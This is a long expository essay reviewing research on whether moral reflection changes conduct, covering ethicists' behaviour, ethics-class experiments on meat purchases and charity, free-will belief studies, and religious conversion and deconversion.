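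Some ethicists may have entered the field because moral questions puzzled them more than most people. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who notices that everyone else has strong feelings about charity, does not share them, and tries to work out by argument what is right. If this kind of reasoning is what brings ethicists' behavior up to average, they should behave better than others where ordinary intuitions are mistaken, perhaps about animals and the environment, and worse in everyday manners, where intuition is a good guide.

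The findings on meat and litter fit the first half of this prediction, but the second half fails. Ethicists were no ruder at conferences and answered student emails at least as often as other professors. The philosophers in the boxcar experiments didn't seem to lack intuitions either, since their average ratings were very close to everyone else's. But they had already studied philosophy, so a proper test would measure students' moral feelings before they had studied any ethics, much as Frey and Meier checked how much economics students gave when they first arrived at university.

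The remaining explanation is that reflection corrupts people as much as it improves them, which combines the booster view with toxic rationalization. A professor who would rather stay home on election day may think it through and realize she ought to vote, but on another day she may talk herself into keeping a library book. Rust and Schwitzgebel also give the example of Robespierre, who convinced himself that the Committee of Public Safety was for the best and did evil he might otherwise have avoided. They predict that ethicists will do better than others where common opinion is wrong, and worse where it is right but people are tempted to ignore it.

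Meat and missing library books are one example of each effect. But conference fees were tempting to avoid too, and ethicists paid them about as often as other philosophers. The two effects would also have to cancel out across many kinds of conduct, which would be quite a coincidence if both were large. If both are small, the explanation is hard to distinguish from the view that reflection does very little. Defenders of the explanation could say that people need elaborate excuses only for serious wrongs, and Schwitzgebel concedes in *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* that the violations he studied were mostly minor.

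The idea that reflection works on narrow topics is the best supported of the five explanations, mainly because of one self-reported result about diet. Several of the explanations could be true at once. An ethicist might follow her intuitions most of the time, change her mind about one subject she has studied for years, and excuse herself from acting on her new view because none of her colleagues do.

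### Scheler's signpost

Rust and Schwitzgebel also mention that ethicists may deliberately keep their work separate from their lives, because it seems unfair to hold them to higher standards just because of their profession. The usual example is Max Scheler, a Catholic German ethicist of the early twentieth century. He behaved notoriously badly, and the gap between his conduct and his teaching does not seem to have troubled him much. Schönegger and Wagner open their paper with his remark that signposts do not walk where they point.

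Schwitzgebel makes the case for separating ethicists' work from their conduct in a post that Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* quotes at length. He argues that ethicists are scholars, and that readers should judge their arguments as they would a chemist's results, without asking how the author lives. An ethicist may also have good reason to distrust her own conclusions. If common sense is a better guide to life than academic ethics, she would be wise not to let a strange new theory change how she treats people.

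Schwitzgebel argues that separating ethical inquiry from personal conduct could make ethicists more honest. If he had to live by his conclusions, he would be strongly motivated not to conclude that he should give away his children's college fund. Without that pressure, he can accept whatever conclusion the argument supports.

Schwitzgebel himself does not accept the separation. He told Medical Xpress (*Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds*, 2013) that "we lose something huge" if moral reflection has only abstract value, since universities teach business and medical ethics partly in the hope of improving people's behaviour. In *New Draft Essay* (2007), he had noted that most philosophers he talked to were untroubled by the idea that ethicists behave no better than others. He thought it should trouble them, because people who devote their careers to ethics should at least notice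 violations of their favourite principles more readily.

Daily Nous raises a different objection, that living by a principle may provide evidence about whether it is true. A philosopher who argues that people should give away most of their income, but has never tried it, doesn't know how it affects a marriage or whether anyone can keep it up. Some of the blog's readers went further and argued, much as Aristotle did, that only a person with decent feelings and habits can recognize what is good.

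This objection does not defeat the argument about bias. Ethics probably needs people with nothing at stake, because someone who could lose a college fund has a motive to reason badly, but it also needs people with something at stake, because they have evidence the others lack. Clarkson learned about the slave trade while competing for a prize and did not intend to act on what he learned. He might have argued less freely had he known that the conclusion would end his career.

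If most ethicists kept their work apart from their lives, we could learn little from surveys of them about people who let an argument affect them. But the replications contain some evidence that many ethicists don't see their work as separate from their lives. Both teams asked professors whether philosophical reflection improves moral behaviour, on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strong agreement. German-speaking ethicists averaged only 5.5, but Chinese ethicists averaged 7.6, slightly higher than other philosophers in China. The two Chinese groups gave similar answers to most of the questions about their own behaviour.

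## Experiments with ethics classes and arguments, 2008 to 2026

Around the year 2000, philosophy majors at the University of Zurich gave to charity more often than other students, but most of the gap was already there in their first semester. Students could add a small donation when they registered for a new semester. In the first semester, 82 per cent of philosophy majors donated, compared with 75 per cent of other students. By the eighth, the figures were 83 and 73 per cent.

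Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, calculated these figures from the records that Frey and Meier had used to study economists. He found a similar pattern at the University of Washington, where 38 per cent of philosophy majors gave in their first year and 31 per cent in their last, compared with 21 and 19 per cent of other students. He found no detectable change in philosophy majors' giving at either university, but there were few of them, and at Washington the true change could have been anything from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 3.

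Studies comparing ethics professors with their colleagues lack even these baseline figures. Random assignment makes baseline figures less necessary, because students who already care about animals are equally likely to read an argument about meat or one about charity. But researchers still can't tell from random assignment which part of a class caused a difference, since a class includes a teacher and classmates as well as an argument.

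### Cheating at word puzzles

Schwitzgebel's review found only two studies that directly measured how ethics classes affect conduct. James Bloodgood and colleagues (2008) offered 230 business students money for finding words in puzzles. The students reported their own scores and threw their sheets in a bin, and the researchers later retrieved the sheets and counted the circled words. Sixteen per cent of the students had claimed more words than they had circled. Students who had taken business ethics were no less likely to do this overall, though the course may have reduced it among intelligent students and less religious ones. Some of the 16 per cent may have been honest people who didn't bother to circle every word on a sheet they were about to throw away.

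Brian Mayhew and Pamela Murphy (2009) let business students report their own scores on a trivia quiz. Students who had taken an ethics course exaggerated as much as others when their reports were anonymous, but less when they were not. Mayhew and Murphy concluded that the course had taught students what others expected of them without making them care about it. They did not assign students to the course at random.

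Far more studies had asked students for their opinions. Two reviews published in 2009 found that ethics teaching improved students' answers by about 0.28 of a standard deviation in university business courses and 0.42 in the sciences. The smaller gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Schwitzgebel distrusted even these modest figures because the people asking the questions had often just taught the students, and because one of the best-known studies had a control group of six.

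He also listed ways an ethics class could make students behave worse. It might give them practice at inventing excuses, or weaken their intuitive sense of right and wrong, as Williams and Baier feared. Business students who read about executives getting away with fraud might decide that their own small dishonesties hardly matter.

### A week on meat or on charity

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured conduct outside the laboratory in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* Before the study, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because American ethicists ate much like their colleagues.

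One experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Teaching assistants led weekly discussion groups, and for one week about half the groups discussed eating meat while the rest discussed giving to charity. The meat groups read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", which argues that modern meat production causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason to cause it. The charity groups read an article by Peter Singer arguing that people should give the money they spend on luxuries to organizations that save lives. Each group then discussed its reading for fifty minutes. Students could also watch a short film at home. The film for the meat groups included footage from factory farms, and a third of the students in those groups watched all of it.

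The assignment was only roughly random. In the spring, the researchers paired most groups so that one on each topic met at the same time, and opened places in both a few at a time, so students had no visible reason to choose one over the other. They couldn't do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose the topic of meat were vegetarians.

About a week later, 1,032 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Forty-three per cent of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity.

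The researchers obtained records of 13,642 food purchases that 495 of the students made on campus with their identity cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out small snacks. Before the discussion, 52 per cent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Before rounding, the difference between the two changes is 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 6, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points.

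The students bought less meat for at least several weeks. In the two weeks after the discussion, 47 per cent of their purchases contained meat, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no sign that the figure later rose. But most of the discussions took place in November and the records ended in December, so we don't know whether the change lasted into the next year. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. The researchers checked every purchase by the students who bought the least meat and found only one who had clearly switched from buying meat before the discussion to buying only vegetarian food afterwards. Most of the decline seems to have come from many students buying slightly less meat.

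The receipts also covered only some campus restaurants, and nobody recorded what students ate at home. Purchases without meat included expensive coffees, crisps and chocolate, so some students may have replaced a burger with snacks. The researchers tried to get more consistent data by sending each student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third used it. In each group, 18 of the students who used the voucher (about 10 per cent) bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. The margin of error was 6 points, so this result neither confirms nor seriously contradicts the receipts.

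Singer's argument about charity may have backfired. Students who had read it were slightly less inclined than students in the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Perhaps they resented the criticism. They may also have realized how much he was asking them to give up, since his examples of luxuries include spending $200 a month in restaurants. The researchers did not measure what anyone gave to charity.

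### With and without the film

In a follow-up published in 2021, Schwitzgebel and colleagues examined whether the film or the vegetarian teachers had caused this result. They studied 730 students in three courses at the same university. Every discussion group read Rachels, but only half watched the film, this time in class. The teaching assistants, most of whom ate meat, kept discussion as unemotional as they could in the groups that didn't watch it.

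The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35 to 51 per cent in the groups that watched the film and from 37 to 56 per cent in the other groups. At the end of class, each teaching assistant left the room and students could promise anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Thirty-six per cent of students who had seen the film promised, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Most of those who promised said later that they had kept their word.

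The table shows what students at Riverside bought in the two studies, counting only purchases of at least $4.99.

| Group | Purchases with meat before (%) | Purchases with meat after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First study, discussed meat | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| First study, discussed charity | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Second study, discussed meat with film | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| Second study, discussed meat without film | 50.0 | 46.8 |
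| Second study, not in these courses | 52.0 | 53.0 |

In the second study, the share of purchases containing meat fell by 11.5 percentage points more with the film than without it. The margin of error is almost as large, and it is an underestimate because it treats each purchase as independent, although only 113 students made them all. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, the share containing meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent with the film and from 30 to 25 per cent without it. The fall without the film was only just statistically significant, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the film was not necessary for a substantial change in behaviour. They may be right, but the film could still have caused more than half of the fall among students who saw it.

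The comparison with other students is also weaker than in the first study, because the 226 students in the last row of the table had not chosen these philosophy courses. They had only enrolled at the university at about the same time. But until the week of the discussion, both groups bought meat at the same rate, which makes it less likely that the students in the courses were already changing their diets.

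### Climate, health and pamphlets

In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) followed students for much longer. They randomly chose five of ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to hear a 50-minute talk about meat, while the other five heard about economic inequality. They then examined more than 100,000 meals that 213 students bought over three years.

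Compared with the control group, students who heard the talk became 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal with meat. The effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Some of this growth occurred because older students, who had responded less, graduated. Among the 145 students who stayed all three years, the yearly figures were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7, and Jalil and colleagues interpret the effect as roughly constant.

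This is hard to reconcile with an earlier report on the same trial. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues' summary of that report, the treated students' meat purchases fell from 58 per cent to 54 but returned to about the starting level by the end of the first year. The later analysis adjusts for the date and for which students were buying, which may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers also assigned whole classes, so the trial is closer to a comparison of ten classes than of 213 people. They allowed for this in their calculations, but the usual corrections are unreliable with so few classes.

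The talk was also only partly about ethics. About 25 minutes covered climate change and 20 covered health, and students heard that Americans eat three times as much meat as experts consider healthy. They also played a game of guessing which foods had the smaller carbon footprint, received a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls, and finally heard an appeal to eat less meat. A student who ate less meat afterward may have done so for her health, without changing her moral views.

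The same three researchers and the economist Menbere Haile had already tested a more purely moral message in *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021). They stopped 685 students on an American campus and gave each student one of two pamphlets at random. One described how factory farms treat animals, asked readers to stop eating meat and advised them on how to do so. The other was about the cruelty of breeding puppies for sale. Over two academic years and about 200,000 meals, the farm-animal pamphlet had no detectable effect on meat-eating overall. The researchers could rule out an average reduction of 1.9 percentage points or more.

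Haile and colleagues did find small changes in the first two months, when men chose less poultry and fish and women chose less beef. They could not explain this pattern and did not expect it to recur in another study. Their trial is still the best designed of those on meat, because they assigned each student individually and recorded far more meals by far more people than the philosophy studies did. It suggests that giving students facts and moral reasons does little to change what they eat, though some may never have read the pamphlet.

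### Which part of the class mattered

When the first Riverside study came out, Cokelet said in a press release that it was evidence that reason can be "in the driver's seat" for some people. Schwitzgebel wrote in the comments on Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* that this was not one of the study's claims.

One test is how much of the fall in purchases the change in opinion could explain. In the second study, students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases after the class, and those who disagreed bought it in 50 per cent. The share who thought it was unethical had risen by 17 points. If each student who changed her mind also went from the higher rate to the lower one, the share of purchases containing meat would have fallen by

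0.17 × 15 ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

but it fell by about 9. This estimate is rough. A student might go from mild to strong disapproval without moving between the two categories, and one questionnaire is an imprecise measure of what anyone believes. But most of the fall seems to have come from something other than students newly deciding that eating meat is wrong.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. Some students may already have thought eating meat was wrong, and the class may have prompted them to act more consistently on that belief, for example by deciding to order the vegetarian option the next day. Others may have found ham less appetizing after reading about pigs, in which case their values may not have changed.

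The film was the most emotional part of the class, but it had no detectable effect on students' opinions or promises. In the comments on Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel wondered whether it sometimes backfired because students found it heavy-handed. Students who saw it may still have bought less meat, without becoming more convinced. A commenter named Joe objected to treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Feeling horrified by a cage too small to turn around in may be part of understanding what is wrong with it, and an experiment that adds or removes a film cannot separate the two.

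Classmates clearly influenced whether students promised to avoid meat. In one discussion group 1 student in 19 promised, and in another 11 in 14 did, a wider range than chance would produce. One teaching assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they would promise, which seemed to encourage the others. Perhaps the students also learned in discussion that more of their classmates worried about meat than they had thought. This would help explain why a class changes students even though ethicists don't behave differently from their colleagues, since the ethicists have known for years what their colleagues eat. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has offered another explanation, that professors had already changed when they were students.

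Another commenter on Daily Nous argued that students who read only one side of a debate would guess that their professor was a vegetarian and that agreeing would help their grades. He thought that a good ethics class presents several positions, and that students would then choose whichever supported what they already believed. Schwitzgebel replied that instructors often assign one article defending a minority view because students can easily come up with the objections themselves.

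Teachers' expectations probably did affect what students said. In the second study, some teaching assistants revealed that they were vegetarian and others that they ate meat. The vegetarians' students condemned meat more strongly and were more likely to promise to avoid it (31 per cent compared with 20). But meat purchases fell by about the same amount in the two groups. In both studies, the students didn't know that anyone was looking at their receipts, so few can have chosen their lunch to get a better grade.

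None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of the argument. The closest is the half of the second study in which students had the reading and discussion but no film. Those students changed their opinions a great deal and their purchases a little.

### Arguments for giving money

The effects of written arguments are easier to isolate than those of classes, because someone reading alone at a computer has no classmates and no teacher to please. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020), including Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, gave online participants a version of Singer's argument that people who would save a drowning child should also help distant strangers. They added that people may have evolved to care more about those nearby, but that this is no reason to think distant people matter less. Greene had earlier helped write a similar argument about disgust and incest, the one that lost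 its apparent advantage when Czech researchers repeated the experiment.

Other participants saw an emotional appeal with a picture of one child in need, a method charities have long used. The argument and the emotional appeal each led people to donate more than a control group did, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. They had predicted that combining them would work better than either alone, but they detected no such advantage.

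Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May had less success with arguments. In a series of online experiments, they gave people philosophical arguments for charity, a true-to-life story about a child helped by donations, or both. The story increased donations, but the arguments alone did not reliably do so.

In 2019, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman announced a contest for a short philosophical argument that would persuade people to give to charity. They received about a hundred entries and tested the most promising ones on participants who had a chance of winning $10 and could promise any part of it to charity. In the winning entry, Lindauer and Singer wrote that a $25 donation can prevent one person from going blind from trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries. They argued that most parents would pay at least $25,000 to save their own child's sight if they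 could afford it, and that another child's suffering surely matters more than a thousandth as much. People who read this argument promised $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 for people who read a passage from a school science book.

An increase of $1.40, or 54 per cent, is large for one paragraph. But this paragraph won a contest to find the most persuasive of many arguments, and an average one would do less. It also combines several things that might persuade someone, including the fact that the cure is cheap, which many readers won't have known, and a request to imagine their own child going blind. Finally, giving away part of a prize one may never win is much easier than giving away a salary.

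### Weakening belief in free will

Students who buy fewer burgers have, if anything, refined their habits, unlike Plato's lawless young men. Teachers sometimes hear of larger upheavals. Alan White, who taught introductory ethics, wrote on Daily Nous that two former students had told him his lecture on Kant led them to divorce. He used to compare staying with someone for comfort, without deep care, to a mild form of prostitution. Both students said they were much happier. A study of dining receipts would not have detected either case.

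Psychologists have come closer to testing destabilization by challenging people's belief in free will. Many people think nobody deserves blame for an act they did not freely choose, so someone who stops believing in free will might feel less bound by moral rules in general. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) had 30 students each read one of two passages by Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA. One passage called free will an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will.

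The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar first, and asked them to press it. Those who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear for 14 of the 20 sums on average, and the others for about 10. In a second experiment, students marked their own tests, shredded their answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read statements denying free will paid themselves more.

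These results attracted wide attention, but other researchers have mostly failed to replicate them. One replication of the first experiment, with about twice as many students, found no significant effect. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with about 2,500 people and also largely failed to reproduce the results. Even the first step was difficult, because reading a passage against free will often did little to change people's beliefs about it.

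Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, later combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will reduced belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that this affected how people behaved or judged others.

Given such a small change in belief, even a real effect on conduct would be hard to find. Suppose that belief in free will correlates with honesty at 0.3 and that the belief causes the whole correlation, which is generous. The passage would then make people less honest by

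0.29 × 0.3 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations,

and an experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Vohs and Schooler had about 15.

The free-will experiments are therefore good evidence that one short argument doesn't turn honest people into cheats. They are much weaker evidence about Plato's young man, whose convictions about justice are refuted again and again. A student who has just read two pages of Crick still has her old habits, and may stop thinking about free will within hours. A proper test of Plato's case would assign people to years of refutation, and an ethics committee would probably not approve it.

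### Philosophy majors

Students who choose philosophy do spend years arguing about such questions. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez (2025) examined the records of more than 600,000 American students to find out whether studying philosophy makes people better thinkers. Philosophy majors scored higher than students in every other major on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and more often reported good habits of mind, such as asking questions and looking for evidence. They were already unusually able and curious when they started university, but they remained ahead after the researchers adjusted for those differences.

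This is stronger evidence than a comparison of graduates but weaker than an experiment. Two students with the same scores at 18 can still differ in how much they enjoy arguing, and the one who enjoys it more is more likely to choose philosophy and to keep improving regardless of what she studies. Students who got nothing from philosophy may have switched to another subject. The habits of mind are also self-reported, and students who have heard for four years that philosophers question everything may readily say that they do too.

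A habit of asking for evidence might change a student's values by leading her to give up a prejudice or to distrust something true that her parents taught her. The survey tracked neither change. The philosophy majors at Zurich and Washington may well have become better at reasoning during their degrees too, but they gave to charity about as often when they left as when they arrived.

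## Religious conversion and deconversion, from James to the panel studies

Researchers cannot assign people to lose their religion, but millions of people lose one anyway, and others acquire one. Either change is usually far larger than any change a fifty-minute class produces. A child in a devout family learns how to behave mostly from examples, and she also learns that God requires it. If she stops believing as an adult, she loses that reason but still has the habits. Plato thought a young man in a similar position would end up following his appetites, and studies that track people before and after they change religion come fairly close to testing his prediction.

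### James on sudden and gradual conversion

William James, an American psychologist and philosopher, gave the Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh and published them in 1902. In Lecture IX he defined conversion as the process, gradual or sudden, by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religious realities. He thought each person has a central group of ideas that he is devoted to and acts on, while other ideas stay at the edges of his mind, sometimes for years. In a convert, religious ideas move from the edge to the centre. James used himself as a non-religious example. When he was young, his father read aloud the part of Lord Gifford's will that founded the lectures, and it seemed as remote from his life as Mars, but now he was putting all his energy into delivering them.

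Some of the converts James described changed within minutes. In 1829 a young American called Stephen Bradley heard a Methodist preach on the last judgment and came home unmoved. About five minutes after he went to bed, his heart began to race and he felt intensely happy and humble. The next morning he prayed with his neighbours, though he had never prayed in public before. James did not know how Bradley lived afterwards. He knew more about S. H. Hadley, a homeless drunkard in New York, who listened to 25 or 30 people at a mission describe how they had stopped drinking, then knelt and asked Jesus for help. Hadley said he never wanted whiskey again, and he worked to rescue other drunkards. The psychologist James Leuba remarked that such a story contains very little doctrine.

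Tolstoy's conversion took about two years and involved much more thinking. As James tells it in *Lecture VIII*, Tolstoy had concluded that life was meaningless, then noticed that he had reasoned only about finite life. Ordinary people believed in something infinite and lived contentedly. He decided that his trouble was with the life of the educated upper classes, not with life itself, and he took up the life of the peasants. But he had also decided that he had no right to trust his own reasoning over the answers that faith gave. James thought the crisis came from a clash between Tolstoy's character and the way he had been living.

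James recognized that people can also convert away from religion. One December night the French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy paced his room for hours, following his thoughts until none of his childhood beliefs was left. He wrote that he clung to them like a shipwrecked sailor clinging to pieces of his ship. But he also wrote that he had stopped being a Christian long before and only discovered it that night. He had hidden it from himself because too many loyalties made it dreadful to admit.

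James explained fast and slow conversions in much the same way. Habit can hold a set of beliefs in place for a while after experience has weakened it, until a new perception or an emotional shock makes it collapse. New information can speed this up, so arguments play some part. But in a later lecture in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James wrote that reason "finds arguments for our conviction" and "hardly ever engenders it". He thought the same was true in love and politics. A century later, Haidt made a very similar claim about moral judgment.

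James's cases cannot show how rare reasoned conversions are, because he chose the most striking first-hand accounts he could find. He passed quickly over people who had built new habits by deliberate effort because he thought them less interesting. Streib and Keller (2004), in *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences*, describe how later psychologists corrected this. James Pratt complained in 1920 that his colleagues had borrowed the sudden conversion from evangelical theology, and in 1929 Elmer Clark found that few people had experienced anything like it. By the 1970s, researchers studying new religious movements were describing more active converts, who think about what they are doing but still tend to try out a group's way of life before they accept its beliefs, and who may go through several groups.

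### What changes in a convert

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999), in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, reviewed a century of research and concluded that whether conversion changes personality depends on what one means by personality. Conversion seems to have almost no effect on basic traits, such as how outgoing or anxious a person is, but it can profoundly change people's goals, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, and their sense of who they are and what their lives are for. A shy and tidy man who converts will probably still be shy and tidy, but he may now spend his Saturdays preaching door to door. Paloutzian and his colleagues found the same pattern for sudden and gradual conversions, and for old and new religions.

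They also warned that most of the research was retrospective or compared different people at a single time. A convert who has learned to describe his old life as empty will describe it that way to a researcher, even if it didn't feel empty when he was living it.

Studies that begin before anyone converts avoid this problem, but they need many participants. Dolan (2018) reports that C. Harry Hui and colleagues in Hong Kong tracked 711 Chinese people from 2009 to 2012. Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 had converted by the end. The study linked conversion to changes in personal values and psychological symptoms, which fits the review. However, comparing 46 converts with 409 others can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily miss a smaller change in anything else.

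*Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) drew on a much larger sample, 31,604 New Zealanders surveyed repeatedly over nine years. According to a summary on Patheos, a religion website, converts' personalities did not change before conversion, but afterwards they scored higher on conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or low) and honesty-humility (which covers modesty and a lack of greed).

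These are basic traits, which hardly change, according to the 1999 review. But with so many respondents, even shifts too small for a convert's friends to notice can be statistically significant. The converts also rated themselves, and their new religion, which presumably taught them that modesty is a virtue, may have influenced how they did so. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, still considered the existing evidence inconclusive.

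### Ways of leaving

Psychologists began studying conversion in the 1890s but paid little attention to people who leave a religion until the 1980s, when the public was worried about cults. Heinz Streib and Barbara Keller, at Bielefeld University in Germany, tried to define what all these departures have in common. They started from John Barbour's *Versions of Deconversion* (1994), a study of autobiographies by theologians, philosophers and other writers who had lost their faith. Barbour found four features in most of the stories: doubt about the truth of the beliefs, moral criticism of the group's way of life, emotional suffering, and leaving the community. Streib and Keller added the loss of religious experiences, such as a sense of God's presence or of a purpose in life.

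Philosophical reflection can contribute to the doubt and the moral criticism, but less obviously to the other three criteria. A woman who no longer feels anything when she prays, becomes lonely in her congregation and gradually stops going has met most of them without examining any arguments.

Streib's group questioned 129 people who had left a religious organization in Germany or the United States, along with 1,067 members of similar ones. *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* describes four kinds of life story among those who left. Some were young people who had grown up in a religion and found it constricting. Others had converted to a demanding group in their youth and left it disappointed or angry, sometimes after decades. Still others found their mainstream church too vague and moved to a stricter group. The rest were in middle age or later, had tried one or more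 traditions and were still looking, usually for a more liberal one.

The table shows where the leavers went. It multiplies out the percentages that the university gives, so that each column covers everyone who left.

| After leaving | United States (%) | Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined another religious organization | 34 | 41 |
| Wanted to live without religion | 24 | 35 |
| Practised religion in private only | 26 | 22 |
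| Drawn to new religious ideas without joining anything | 16 | 2 |

Most of these people therefore did not become unbelievers. The researchers first looked for people who had left demanding groups and later broadened the search, so the proportions would be different in a random sample. But Philip Richter and Leslie Francis (1998) surveyed more than 400 people who had left mainline British churches and also found that many still believed in God.

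### The reasons people give

The people in this literature who left religion for the most intellectual reasons are the "amazing apostates" studied by Bob Altemeyer and Bruce Hunsberger (1997). From more than 4,000 students, they picked out 46 who came from religious backgrounds and had become atheists or agnostics. Hunsberger described their departure as "strongly intellectual and rational", the result of a slow and careful search. The apostates gained confidence from it. They did not try to convert anyone else, unlike 24 "amazing believers" who had grown up without faith and later found it.

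These 46 are good evidence that some people reason their way out of a faith, but they made up only about 1 per cent of the students. They may also have needed better reasons than most, because a student from a devout home will face questions from family and friends if he stops going to church, while one whose parents go twice a year can stop without explaining himself.

In surveys of less unusual people, disbelief is still the most common reason or close to it. In 2016 the Public Religion Research Institute asked Americans who had left their childhood religion and not joined another why they had left, and 60 per cent said an important reason was that they had stopped believing its teachings. Twenty-nine per cent cited the religion's treatment of gay and lesbian people, which is a moral criticism. But people who say they stopped believing have not explained why. When the Pew Research Center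 put similar questions to former Catholics with no religion in 2009, 65 per cent said they had stopped believing and 71 per cent said they had gradually drifted away, so many must have given both answers. Their faith may have faded through neglect, as Jouffroy's apparently did, without anyone refuting it.

People's later accounts of leaving a religion probably make it sound more reasoned than it was. In a passage that James quotes, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards described how converts come to tell the story their church expects. Their experience is at first "like a confused chaos", but they dwell on the parts that resemble the expected steps and forget the rest. The public also has firm ideas about what somebody who has left a cult should say, as the sociologist Eileen Barker noted. Barbour thought that readers like stories of lost faith because they believe people have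 a duty to choose their beliefs responsibly, and a story of careful inquiry appeals to such readers more than one of gradually ceasing to attend church.

### Before people leave

Long-term studies can check some of these memories. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, drew on two decades of research with 4,451 respondents in Germany and the United States. They followed 502 of these respondents, measuring them about eight years before and eight years after deconversion. Those who left had already been less religious than those who stayed, and in particular less inclined to think that their religion's texts and teachings were true.

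Leavers had also been more open to new experiences, less outgoing and less happy in their relationships with other people. Chen and Streib also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys hard thinking. It did not stand out as a predictor of leaving, but people who had left scored higher on it afterwards. If that is right, leaving a religion may make people more reflective, rather than reflection making them leave. It would also give leavers another reason to misremember why they left, because people who have come to enjoy arguments since leaving are likely to assume that arguments persuaded them.

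This one result deserves little weight. The preprint *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* tests a long list of predictors and outcomes, and some associations will have come up by chance. It also counts the eight years from when people reported having left their religion, which may have been well after they left.

In New Zealand too, the change began before people left religion. Patheos reports that those who left had already become less agreeable and scored higher on honesty-humility. Agreeable people avoid conflict, so becoming less agreeable might make it easier to disappoint one's family. Or they may already have been quarrelling about religion, and their questionnaire answers reflected it.

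Timing also matters in judging whether losing a faith does damage. In the original Bielefeld study, German leavers showed signs of a mild crisis. They were less emotionally stable, accepted themselves less and got on less well with others than people who had stayed. American leavers showed no such signs. *Predicting deconversion* (Streib and Chen, 2024) found that people who later left had already scored lower on self-acceptance, purpose in life and relations with others. The German figures are therefore weaker evidence for Plato's warning than they first appear, because at least some of the unhappiness came before the loss of faith and may have helped cause it.

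### Values that outlast belief

Godwin kept his Calvinist way of thinking about motives for years after he gave up Calvinism, and researchers have since looked for similar religious residue in large samples. Philip Schwadel and colleagues used a four-wave survey, which followed American teenagers into their twenties, to compare how much importance different groups gave ten basic values, from tradition to pleasure. *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman 2021) reports that people who had left a religion were still similar to people who had kept one, especially in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition. The resemblance was strongest among former evangelicals, who had probably spent the most time in church.

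Those who had left a religion did care more about self-direction, achievement and pleasure than people who had never had one. But these young people still put a high value on following rules, and saying that having a good time matters is far from lawlessness. Plato might still have taken their greater interest in pleasure as slight support for his view.

Other researchers have found residue outside America. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Residue*, surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had once been religious. In all three places, currently religious people described themselves as the most helpful and concerned for others, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. Negative religious beliefs can also linger after people leave, as Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) describe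 in *To Hell With the Devil*.

### Donations, minutes and money games

Most of this evidence is self-reported, but Van Tongeren and colleagues also measured some conduct. In their second study, 1,626 people could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer between 5 and 15 minutes of their time for another survey. Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that religious people donated the most, former believers less, and people who had never been religious the least. Among those who offered time, religious people offered more than both other groups, so the residue of religion appeared in donations but not clearly in offers of time.

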